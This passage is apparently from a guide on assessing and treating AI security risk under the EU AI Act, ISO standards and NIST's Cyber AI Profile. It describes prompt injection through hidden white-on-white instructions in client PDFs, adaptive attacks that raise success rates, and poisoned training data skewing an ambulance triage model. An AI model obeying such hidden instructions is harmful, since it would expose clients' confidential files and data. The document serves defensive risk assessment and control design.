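The difference also appears in practical checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements to checks that an assessor could carry out. For reliability, it lists four: stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately injected faults, and spare components that take over after a failure. For attacks, it lists only *red teaming*, in which testers play the attacker. It also includes a way to hand control to a person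 when the system fails, which is useful for both reliability and attacks.

### The missing European standard

Manufacturers might hope that a harmonised standard would settle how much robustness is enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate requests to CEN and CENELEC, which first combined accuracy and robustness in one draft, prEN 18229-2. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group had dealt with the comments on this draft by the end of January 2026 and was about to send it to the Commission, with the public enquiry to follow.

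By July, the number prEN 18229-2 had been reassigned to a draft on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The data sheet lists no part on accuracy or robustness. Both subjects returned as new projects on 4 August. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listings show accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, but neither listing includes a draft text.

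Anyone who buys these drafts should check the contents first. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a document on transparency.

Under the accelerated timetable that CEN-CENELEC adopted in 2025, the AI Act standards were due by the last quarter of 2026. The robustness standard will almost certainly miss that date. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has been through public enquiry, and CEN-CENELEC include adversarial examples in its scope. Manufacturers can therefore consult a European draft on attacks such as stickers on a stop sign, but they have no draft to consult on robustness to conditions such as snow.

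Separating accuracy from robustness also creates some work for the committees. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers usually measure robustness as accuracy on altered inputs. If the two standards define accuracy differently, a manufacturer could have to test the same model twice.

### Robust accuracy

The usual measure for a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is *robust accuracy*. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change up to a chosen size, written ε (the Greek letter epsilon):

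**Robust accuracy at ε = inputs classified correctly under every change of size ε or less ÷ all test inputs**

For images, the size of a change often means the largest shift in any single colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, and a common benchmark allows each one to move by up to 8, a change people barely notice. When ε is zero, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall, because the model has to be correct under more changes to each input.

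The measure is hard to compute because it covers every allowed alteration of a picture. The benchmark's pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, but each has 3,072 colour values, and each value can take up to 17 settings within the limit. The number of altered versions of one picture has about 3,780 digits, so nobody can try them all.

Researchers can still estimate a range for robust accuracy. If an attack finds one altered version of a picture that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that picture, so the share of pictures that withstand all the attacks is an upper limit. The share for which a mathematical proof shows that the model classifies every allowed version correctly is a lower limit. Suppose a model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 unaltered road signs. Attacks cause it to misclassify 400 of those, and proofs show that it is robust on 300 others. Robust accuracy is then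 between 30% and 55%. A supplier who tests only with attacks will report 55%, the upper limit.

The result also depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. A sticker changes a small group of pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a model that reads signs could have excellent robust accuracy and still fail on a sign with a sticker. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) measured leading image models against several kinds of change and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. The average may be a fair measure for natural conditions if each kind of change is about equally common. But an attacker can choose the kind that works best, so a security assessment should use the worst case.

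Text is harder because it has no agreed equivalent of ε. Deleting the word "not" from a tax letter is a tiny change that should alter the assistant's answer, while rewriting the whole letter in simpler language changes almost every word and should leave the answer the same. Some researchers measure how much word substitution it takes to change a text classifier's answer. That measure suits a spam filter better than an assistant that writes letters, because two good letters can have few words in common.

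### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on assessing the robustness of *neural networks*, the type of model behind most current AI. The first part, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. The second part, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. The third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Its ballot ran until 27 April 2026, according to ETUC, and ISO now lists the voting as closed.

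| Method | How it works | What a good result shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Software tries to prove that no change within a set range alters the output beyond a limit | A guarantee for that range | Proofs become very hard for large models |
| Statistical | Testers compare results on samples of normal and altered inputs | A low failure rate for similar inputs | The sample can miss rare failures |
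| Empirical | People try the system in realistic conditions | The system coped with those conditions | Other conditions may never come up |

ISO (2025) defines robustness in the draft third part as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system could pass such a test, so the draft narrows the definition by using a *domain*, the range of inputs that a system is designed to handle. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is a difficulty inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testers can examine both, but they have to document which one they are testing.

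The domain is less helpful against attackers because they don't have to stay inside it. The draft puts adversarial robustness inside the domain, which works for a slightly altered photograph. It is less clear whether the PDF with instructions in white text on a white background belongs there, because the firm bought the assistant to read PDFs but nobody designed it to follow instructions in them.

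The most useful rule in the draft requires developers to set a pass mark before the test and justify it in writing. This has the same purpose as writing risk criteria before an assessment. But if developers set no pass mark at the start, the draft lets them set one during design, after measuring baseline performance. They could then choose a mark they already know the system will reach.

Several of the draft's other rules would improve an ordinary security assessment:

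- Testers examine each kind of change separately where they can, and then in meaningful combinations, such as snow at night.
- They check again when a model moves to different hardware, because small differences in arithmetic can affect its robustness.
- They repeat the assessment during operation, more often for systems with higher risks.

Under the draft, an organisation can also rely on people to achieve robustness. If the sign reader hands control to the driver whenever an image looks unusual, testers can measure how reliably it detects unusual images. Similarly, the firm could send blurred receipts to an employee.

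The draft sets no numerical pass marks, leaving them to depend on the task and context. Tamponi and colleagues, writing before the draft's December 2025 version, doubted that another general document could give developers enough detail. They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, adding standards for particular fields, and maintaining a public collection of tests that developers can extend. This would work well for road signs, where engineers already know most of the conditions to test. It would take more upkeep for language models, because new attacks appear constantly and developers can easily train a model to pass a published test.

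The draft gives the least help with language models. Its examples for text are swapped letters, random web addresses added to social media posts, and a cheerful phrase added to a passage whose mood the model has to judge. None of these resembles a prompt injection, which can be a long, correctly spelled instruction. The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness recommends counting misclassifications with a fixed limit on how much the input can change. To apply this to an agent that sends emails, a tester would first have to decide what counts as a misclassification.

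One property in the draft, *reachability*, comes close to what the owner of an agent wants to know. It concerns whether an agent, acting step by step, can end up in a particular set of states, such as one where the shop has paid a refund to somebody who isn't owed it. But the draft warns that statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to such a state, and advises using them only when the range of possible outputs is small enough. An agent that writes free text has an enormous range of outputs, so the shop would do better to limit what the payment software accepts.

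### From a test result to a likelihood

For a language model, testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that make the model misbehave. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of 63%:

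**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts**

Testers can use the same formula to estimate how high the success rate could be when every attempt fails. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. Testers who see no successes in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

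The table combines the two calculations. The last column assumes that the true rate is at the upper limit.

| Tests with no success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A supplier who advertises "300 attacks, no successes" has not ruled out a success rate high enough that someone who sends 100 emails would probably get through. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 attacks are too few to show that.

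Both calculations assume independence, which is hard to achieve. If the 300 attempts are really ten tricks, each in 30 slightly different wordings that succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. That would not justify lowering the shop's assumption, made before testing, that the model would follow 20% of hidden instructions. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct tricks as well as the number of attempts.

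The rate can also vary between runs. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that it is specific to a session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest repeating the test several times to get a rough benchmark. They also say that the attempts must suit the application, so a banking chatbot needs attacks about banking. Comparing the rates of two applications could therefore mislead a buyer, even if both reports use the same formula.

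Suppose the shop has 300 independent tests without a success. It can then replace the 20% in its event tree with 1% and keep the figures for the mail filter and the payment software. The expected annual loss without new controls falls from €80,000 to €4,000, within the shop's limit of €25,000. As with the filter, the worst single loss stays at €95,000, so the shop still needs its refund cap.

Even the €4,000 figure is reliable only for attacks like those in the test, because the statistics account for sampling error but not for an attacker who tries a different kind of attack.

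### When attackers adapt

Talluri reports that Geisler and colleagues used a stronger attack to raise the success rate against one defended language model from 2% to 50%. An attacker needs about 35 independent attempts for an even chance of success at the lower rate, but only one at the higher rate.

A larger sample would not have revealed this. If testers had used the weaker attack 300 times and seen six successes, the usual 95% range for the true rate would have been roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, but that range would have applied only to the weaker attack. Talluri is an independent researcher summarising other people's work here, and we can't tell from one model how far rates usually rise. But the result fits the record of broken defences that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

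Testers can allow for some of this by adapting their attacks to the defence, within an agreed budget. Reporting that the success rate rose from 2% to 15% after a week's work is more useful than reporting either figure alone, because it shows how the risk depends on effort. If the rate was still rising when the budget ran out, the assessor should assume that a determined attacker will do better.

The measured rate is therefore best treated as the minimum a skilled attacker could achieve. The assessor can enter it in the register with the date, the model version and the kinds of attack, then repeat the loss calculation with a much higher rate. The previous section showed that the refund cap fails this check when the rate is 50%, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds or a quick way to switch the agent off.

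### What imperfect tests are good for

Test results can still help the shop choose a supplier. If the same attacks succeed against one model 2% of the time and against another 30%, the first is probably the better choice, even if neither figure predicts what a criminal will achieve. ISO's draft likewise recommends some of its measures for comparing models, not for assessing a single model in absolute terms.

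Some evidence suggests that even quick tests can rank models well. Talluri compared a screening test, about 30 times faster than a standard attack, with a full set of attacks on image models. The rankings from the screening test and the full set had a *Kendall correlation* of at least 0.81. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.81 means that both rankings put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order.

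However, Talluri also found evidence in the research literature that new attacks can reverse the order of a leaderboard. The quick test was originally validated on only one family of image models, so its value for language models is unknown. It is probably safe to use a ranking to exclude a supplier that does very badly against simple attacks, but a ranking is a weaker basis for choosing between two suppliers near the top.

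There is a stronger case for tests that catch *regressions*, changes that make a system worse. The shop can keep a fixed set of 300 attacks and run it whenever the supplier changes the model. If six succeeded last month and 40 succeed today, the new version is worse in at least one respect, and the shop can delay the update. This is true even if the 300 attacks don't represent everything a criminal might try. A rise from six to nine could easily be chance, so the shop should repeat the test before complaining to the supplier.

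An improvement is harder to interpret. If the number falls from six to zero, the model may have become more robust, or the supplier may have trained it on those 300 attacks. To tell the difference, the shop can keep some attacks secret and replace them once it has reported them to the supplier.

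## How are controls chosen, and who signs for the risk that remains?

The accountancy firm now has a register of attack scenarios, a rough level of risk for each, and some dated test results. Several scenarios are over its limits. In the treatment step, the firm decides what to do about them, and then somebody has to accept the remaining risk.

### The four options

ISO/IEC 27005 gives an organisation four ways to treat a risk, and most real treatments mix them.

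The firm can *avoid* the risk by not doing what causes it. It could choose not to deploy the assistant at all, which may be right if its clients are unusually sensitive or nobody has time to supervise the system. It can also avoid part of the risk, as it does by keeping client data out of training, so that the model can't leak client records from its training data. But a ban can create a new risk. If the partners refuse to buy an assistant, some employees will paste client letters into a free chatbot at home, where the firm has no access rights, logs or contract. NIST lists this "shadow AI" among the concerns that participants raised at its January 2026 workshop on AI security.

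The firm can *modify* the risk with controls. ISO 31000 divides this option into removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences. For instructions hidden in a PDF, the firm can't remove the source, because anyone can send it a PDF. It has some influence over the likelihood, and more over the consequences because it decides what the assistant can open and send.

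It can *share* the risk, usually through insurance or a contract with a supplier.

Finally, it can *retain* the risk. The firm might accept that the assistant sometimes misreads a figure in a draft, because a reviewer will probably catch the mistake and a more accurate system would cost more than the mistakes do. Retaining a risk in this sense means deciding to keep it, so a risk that stays with the firm because nobody discussed it has not been retained.

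### What insurance and contracts don't cover

Sharing the risk with a supplier is tempting with AI because the weakness is often in the supplier's model. Suppose the supplier charges the firm €6,000 a year and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a leak costs the firm €300,000, it can recover at most 2% of that under the contract. The supplier may also have hundreds of customers on the same model. An attack that works on one will probably work on the others, so the supplier could face all their claims in the same month.

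Insurance pays out after an incident, but it can't make a client's tax records secret again, and clients will complain to the firm regardless of who built the model.

The wording of an insurance policy can also be a problem. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of what companies and researchers told NIST about the security of agents, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said US government definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A policy that covers only unauthorised access could have the same gap, because the insurer may reply that the firm had authorised the assistant to open the file and send the email. The firm should ask about this case before it buys the policy, and get the answer in writing.

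### Clause 6.1.3, step by step

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate must treat its risks in the order set out in the six parts of clause 6.1.3. Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on them in the same order. The firm might apply them to the hidden instructions as follows.

First it chooses an option. It wants the assistant to read clients' documents, so it chooses to modify the risk.

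Next, the firm determines all the controls it needs to carry out that option. It can design them itself or take them from any source. It chooses access rights that cover one client at a time, human approval of outgoing emails, and a log of everything the assistant opens.

The firm turns to Annex A only after it has chosen its controls. Annex A is the standard's own list of 93 controls in four groups (organisational, people, physical and technological), and the firm compares its choices with the list to check that it hasn't left out anything necessary. The list includes a control on deleting information, which makes the firm realise that it never asked what happens to the supplier's copies of client files when the contract ends.

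Many organisations choose controls backwards, starting with Annex A and ticking off what they already have. This is risky for an AI system because Annex A covers information security in general and has no control written for a model that follows instructions in a document. A firm that starts from the list could finish it without considering that problem.

The fourth part is the *Statement of Applicability*. It lists the necessary controls, the reason for each and whether the organisation has implemented it, along with a justification for leaving out any Annex A control. An extract from the firm's statement might look like this:

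| Control | Source | Needed? | Reason | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to information | Annex A, 8.3 | Yes | A hidden instruction must not reach another client's files | Yes |
| Delete information no longer required | Annex A, 8.10 | Yes | The supplier holds copies of client files | No, due in March |
| Named employee approves outgoing emails | Firm's own | Yes | A hidden instruction must not send data out of the firm | Yes |
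| Secure coding | Annex A, 8.28 | No | The firm writes no software | Not applicable |

The second row shows that an organisation can list a control as necessary before implementing it, so a customer reading a supplier's statement should start with the last column. The fourth row may need another look if employees write the assistant's standing instructions, because that is close to programming and makes "the firm writes no software" a weak justification. If a supplier sells an AI product but its statement lists only Annex A controls, a customer could reasonably ask where it has dealt with attacks on the model.

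The fifth part is the *risk treatment plan*, which sets out how the organisation will implement the listed controls. ISO 31000 recommends that a plan cover the reasons for the choice, the people accountable, the actions, resources and deadlines, and how the organisation will measure progress. The sixth part is the risk owner's approval, which comes after the controls.

### What became of the "control objective"

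The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 grouped the 114 controls in its Annex A under 35 control objectives. The 2022 edition dropped the objectives from both the annex and clause 6.1.3. The companion catalogue, ISO/IEC 27002, gives each control a "purpose" instead. An organisation can therefore conform to the current standard without writing any control objectives.

The term "control objective" is still used elsewhere, with different meanings. In ISO/IEC 42001, it is a heading with several controls under it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses it for each entry in its AI Controls Matrix. Comparing the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 with the 243 control objectives in the matrix is therefore not much use.

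It still makes sense for the firm to write its own objectives. Whichever product it buys, the firm can judge whether it has met an objective such as "Nothing written in a document can make the assistant open another client's files", but it could implement every control on a list and still not meet that objective.

### Three catalogues of AI controls

Since the firm can take controls from any source, it can supplement Annex A with a set written for AI.

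| Set | Size | What it adds to ordinary security controls | Drawback for a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | 38 controls under nine objectives | Effects on people, origin and quality of data, duties shared with suppliers | Little about attackers |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles over five life-cycle phases | Security duties for each role, from design to disposal of the model | Many duties fall on developers |
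| AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives in 18 domains | Model security, and who in the supply chain is responsible for each control | Very long |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a Statement of Applicability, and the controls in its annex are mainly about running AI responsibly. They cover policies, roles, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for outsiders, use, and relationships with suppliers and customers. Some, such as those on the origin of data and on event logs, also help with security, but none is specifically about resisting attackers. The firm could put all 38 controls in place and still give the assistant a login that opens every client's file, so it would also need ISO/IEC 27001 or something similar.

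ETSI's standard is closer to what a security engineer would expect. Four of its principles cover design, five development, one deployment, two maintenance and one the end of the system's life. It calls for an inventory of assets that includes models and prompts, security tests before release, and monitoring of the system's behaviour. The last principle covers disposal. If a supplier trained a model on confidential letters and deletes only the letters when the contract ends, the model may still be able to repeat parts of them.

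The standard also requires developers to tell the system's operator about any threat they can't resolve, and requires the operator to tell users. The firm could ask its supplier for a list of these threats. If the supplier says there are none for a language model, it probably hasn't looked for them.

The AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance first published in July 2025, is based on the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services and adds a domain on model security. Most practically, it assigns responsibility for each control among the companies involved, such as the model's developer, the company that builds the application and the customer. A firm with ten employees won't work through all 243 controls, but it could filter the spreadsheet for those assigned to customers and send its supplier questions about the rest.

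### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has instead annotated a framework that many organisations already use. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) contains 106 *outcomes*, short statements of what a good security programme achieves. A *profile* adapts these outcomes to a particular subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to AI. NIST released it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025.

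The draft has three focus areas. *Secure* is about protecting AI systems, such as the firm's assistant. *Defend* is about using AI for security work, such as sorting thousands of alerts. *Thwart* is about withstanding attackers who use AI, such as a criminal who fakes a partner's voice on the phone. In each area, every outcome gets a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational"). An organisation may want to address higher-priority outcomes sooner, but the ranking doesn't reflect how hard they are to achieve, and Megas and colleagues insist that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority.

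The outcome most relevant to the hidden instructions is PR.AA-05. It requires an organisation to set out access permissions in a policy, then manage, enforce and review them, giving each user the least access that will do (*least privilege*) and dividing sensitive tasks between people (*separation of duties*). For all three areas, the draft advises organisations to treat AI systems as a separate kind of user with permissions of their own, and to give an agent only what its role needs. It then adds the following:

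| Focus area | Priority | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so they may need new access policies |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins; organisations should review an agent's privileges periodically, as for other privileged accounts |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but strong access policies matter because AI lets attackers guess passwords on a large scale |

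This advice is sound but not very detailed, and an organisation still has to decide for itself which folders its agent may open. The remark about unusual logins also appears word for word under another outcome on managing identities, where it fits better.

Some of the priorities are hard to explain. GV.RM-02, the outcome on stating risk appetite and tolerance, gets a 2 for Secure, although every treatment decision depends on knowing those limits. The outcome on incident response plans gets a 3 for Secure, although it comes with some of the draft's most specific advice. That advice is to reduce a model's access during an incident and to keep earlier versions of the model, and perhaps of its data, so that staff can restore them.

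### What the 2026 workshops criticised

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, including those from the January workshop. Many commenters found the priorities confusing and wanted to know how NIST had set them. In the draft, NIST calls the prioritization a "subjective exercise" based on field observations and expert opinion.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, offered four options: keep the three priority levels but define them better, add a fourth level, replace priorities with a measure of how far AI changes the usual practice, or drop priorities. NIST prefers to drop them, arguing that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that the ratings could conflict with those in other profiles, and that they would soon be out of date.

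Those are good reasons, and an organisation that has assessed its own risks shouldn't need NIST to rank them. But workshop participants also wanted more help for small organisations, and a small firm with money for three improvements would lose the only part of the draft that suggests where to begin. The third option might have served such a firm better, because it would have shown where existing security practices fall short.

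Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST uses wherever it found nothing specific to AI. They said the phrase is vague and could hide real differences, such as attacks through prompts. It is sometimes accurate. In NIST's example, encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which avoids the argument over what counts as standard. But NIST would still define the new phrase to mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk. The change therefore only partly answers the commenters, because any difference that NIST missed would stay hidden.

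The third complaint was about agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session reports that some commenters wanted a separate section on agents, some wanted them covered throughout, and others wanted them covered only under selected outcomes, which is the option NIST favours. Commenters also asked for more on *zero trust*, the principle that a system should check every request and trust no user, device or agent by default.

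The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* objects that the draft profile doesn't address the new demands that autonomous agents will place on identity management. The objection is only partly fair, because the draft tells organisations to give AI systems unique, traceable identities and bind them cryptographically to their credentials. It has much less on agents that interact with other agents without human supervision.

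Some of the requests conflict. In January, participants asked NIST to leave out overly specific guidance, because it would soon become outdated, but also to add use cases and worked examples.

NIST had planned to use the spring sessions to complete a fuller draft, but its project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". On that page, NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI". The December 2025 draft keeps its old title, so finding all the documents may require searching for both names.

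### The control overlays

The Profile describes outcomes, and a companion project is meant to supply the controls through overlays on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An *overlay* adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in values that the catalogue leaves open, or adding explanations. NIST first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) under the same executive order.

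The method in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) resembles the ISO sequence. NIST picks a use case, does a model risk assessment, looks for gaps between the risks and existing controls, and adapts controls to fill those gaps. It identifies the attacks using its own taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues.

Only the overlay for predictive AI has any published content, and so far it is an annotated outline. The outline (NIST, 2026) uses two cases, a model that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The second is riskier because strangers supply the input and the employer updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. The outline lists 11 example controls and 48 further candidates, ranging from penetration testing to automatic voltage control.

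The sample entry for AC-06, the catalogue's control on least privilege, shows what an overlay adds. The Profile also lists AC-06 under the outcome PR.AA-05. The overlay entry states that the control is already in NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact, that it applies continuously, and that access to the AI system may be part of the organisation's wider login arrangements. It adds that the organisation should identify the minimum access rights for users, services, models and data pipelines.

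The stated aim of that entry is to ensure that only the right people can use the model. That suits a model that predicts breakdowns, but with an agent, the organisation also has to protect everything else from the model, which is a larger job. The overlay for agents is the last planned volume, although an agent-specific profile or overlay was among the most common requests in the filings that the Technology Policy Institute summarised.

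The overlays also assume that an organisation has already implemented the whole moderate set, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. That is reasonable for a federal agency but not for a small accountancy firm. NIST has asked for alternatives and says it will revisit the assumption.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST updated its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page in October, the page still offered only the concept paper and the January outline.

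### Prompt injection, control by control

ISO/IEC 27005 classifies controls as *preventive* if they stop an event, *detective* if they reveal it, and *corrective* if they limit or repair the damage. The table below calls the third kind "consequence-limiting" to include limits the firm sets in advance. The European draft prEN 18282 reserves the word "control" for measures of this kind.

A control's category can depend on the event. An access limit prevents a leak but does nothing to prevent the event considered here, in which the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a client's PDF. Most of the controls are on the list NIST drew up for its May session.

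| Type | Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Software labels outside text as untrusted and separates it from the firm's instructions | Makes the model less likely to obey the text | The model may ignore the label |
| Preventive | A filter blocks documents that contain suspicious instructions | Stops familiar attacks before the model reads them | The attacker finds a new wording |
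| Detective | A log records each document, action and approval | Shows which clients an attack affected | Nobody reads it until a client complains |
| Detective | An alarm sounds when the assistant behaves unusually, such as opening 20 files in a minute | Gives an employee a chance to step in | A slow attack resembles normal work |
| Consequence-limiting | The assistant gets a temporary login for one client's files | Keeps other clients' files out of reach | The current client's file is still exposed |
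| Consequence-limiting | An employee approves each outgoing email | Puts a person between the data and the attacker | A busy employee approves without reading |
| Consequence-limiting | Staff can disable the assistant's account and restore an earlier setup | Stops the attack and lets work resume | Somebody has to notice the attack first |

Although no control in the table is reliable alone, they do not all fail for the same reason. An attacker's wording can defeat both preventive controls at once, but it cannot make an expired login work again.

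### Why permissions often matter more than filters

Suppose the firm has 800 clients and buys a filter that stops 99% of malicious documents. If an attacker sends 200 of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is about 87%. If the assistant can open every file and obeys the instruction in that document, all 800 clients are exposed. Suppose instead that the firm has no filter but gives the assistant a login for one client at a time. An attacker's instruction will almost certainly reach the assistant, but the assistant can open only that one client's file.

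The two controls also fail for different reasons. An attacker can keep rewriting a text until the filter misjudges it, but the file server checks only whether the login has access to the file. Access rights can still be wrong, usually because somebody set them carelessly, but the firm can find that mistake in its monthly test and correct it permanently.

Permissions also limit accidents. If the assistant confuses two clients called Martin, a filter has nothing malicious to detect, but the login still blocks the second file. Such limits matter more as agents take on more work. A filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make one mistake a day at 99.9% and one every hundred days at 99.999%. Even the more reliable agent would need limits on the damage a single mistake can do.

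According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most repeated requests in comments to NIST included an enforcement layer that follows fixed rules, and agents with their own identities and narrowly limited credentials. These requests suggest consensus among many commenters, but they aren't evidence that the controls work, and some of the companies that file such comments also sell products of this kind.

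Restricting permissions has limits as a control. A public chatbot that only answers questions may have no permissions worth restricting. If the harm is in what it writes, such as instructions for making a weapon, the developer has to rely on training and filters. Some agents need broad access to be useful. An assistant that sorts a partner's whole mailbox must be able to read all of it, though it doesn't need to be able to send anything. Leaking data requires both access to private data and a way to send it out, so removing either one prevents the leak.

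Permissions also tend to grow. For example, someone may give the assistant access to a second folder to finish an urgent report and forget to remove it. Six months later, the Statement of Applicability still lists access as restricted, but the assistant can still open the folder. Megas and colleagues recommend reviewing agents' privileges periodically, which is dull work but probably more useful than upgrading the filter.

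The firm should still buy a decent filter if it can afford one, because it leaves staff fewer incidents to deal with, and a sudden rise in blocked documents is a useful warning.

### The signature

The last part of clause 6.1.3 requires the risk owner's approval of the treatment plan and acceptance of the residual risk. The owner can approve the plan without accepting the risk. For example, a partner may agree that access limits are the right plan but still think the remaining risk is too high. The firm then needs more controls or has to give up the feature.

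The risk owner should be someone who can switch the system off and whose budget or reputation would suffer if it went wrong. For the assistant, that is probably the partner who runs the tax practice. The security officer can advise, but by signing would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who may never have read about it. The supplier can't sign either, no matter how much of the risk comes from its model.

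A signature under "residual risk: medium" is nearly worthless. The firm could write something like this instead:

> The assistant may follow instructions hidden in a client's document. It could then put false figures into that client's draft return, and a reviewer might miss them. It cannot open other clients' files or send emails without approval. We tested this in November with version 4 of the model. I accept this risk until 1 June, or until the supplier changes the model or we give the assistant a new tool, whichever comes first.

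The statement is written so that the partner can disagree with any sentence in it. It includes expiry conditions because the risk can change even if nobody at the firm does anything. For the same reason, the owner of the shop's refund agent should see two loss estimates before signing, the ordinary one and one for a successful new attack.

The partner signed for the risk that remains once all the controls are working, but the firm's deletion control isn't due until March. Until then, the firm would carry more risk than the partner accepted. It can delay the launch, keep the most sensitive clients off the system until the control is working, or ask for a separate signature for the months before March.

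Sometimes an owner wants to accept a risk that is over the limit. The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 allowed this if the decision maker wrote down the reasons for overriding the criteria, which is a sensible rule to keep. One exception with a written reason may mean that the limit was badly set. If the firm finds five in a year, all signed by the partner who wanted the assistant, the other partners should decide whether the limit still restricts the risks the firm accepts.

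## What does European law require when the risk falls on other people?

The partner who signed for the tax assistant accepted that it might put false figures into a client's return. The client, who never agreed to the risk, may then have to pay a penalty. The client can at least complain, sue or find another accountant, but other AI systems affect people who have never heard of the company that built them.

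Suppose a company sells ambulance services a model that reads transcripts of emergency calls and suggests who should get the next ambulance. An attacker alters some of the training data, and the model starts to give low priority to calls from one housing estate. The company might lose a contract, but someone on the estate might die waiting for an ambulance. The directors' appetite for risk can settle how much money the company puts at risk, but it gives callers no reason to accept a risk to their lives.

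For AI, ISO adds a second assessment alongside the ordinary risk assessment. The EU instead treats the software as a product that must be safe enough before anyone sells it.

### The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks to its own objectives, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does. It also requires an *AI system impact assessment*, a separate process in which the organisation works out how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation has to document the results and consider them in its risk assessment.

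The software company's own risk register might list a lost contract, a lawsuit and the cost of retraining the model. Its impact assessment would list delayed treatment and identify the callers most exposed to it, such as people who speak the local language badly, whose transcripts probably contain more errors. The company might never pay for that harm, so an assessment of its own losses could easily miss it.

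The standard sets no level of harm at which the organisation must stop. If the company recorded and considered that a caller might die, then launched the product anyway, an auditor could still find that it had followed the process. Buscemi and colleagues also write that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for management processes but gives no procedures for verifying that a system meets the AI Act.

### Article 9 and product safety

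The AI Act places most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, here the ambulance service. Annex III lists the classification of emergency calls among its high-risk uses, so Article 9 requires the software company to run a risk management system throughout the product's life.

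The company has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate them for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add what it learns from monitoring the product after sale. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then limit those it can't remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

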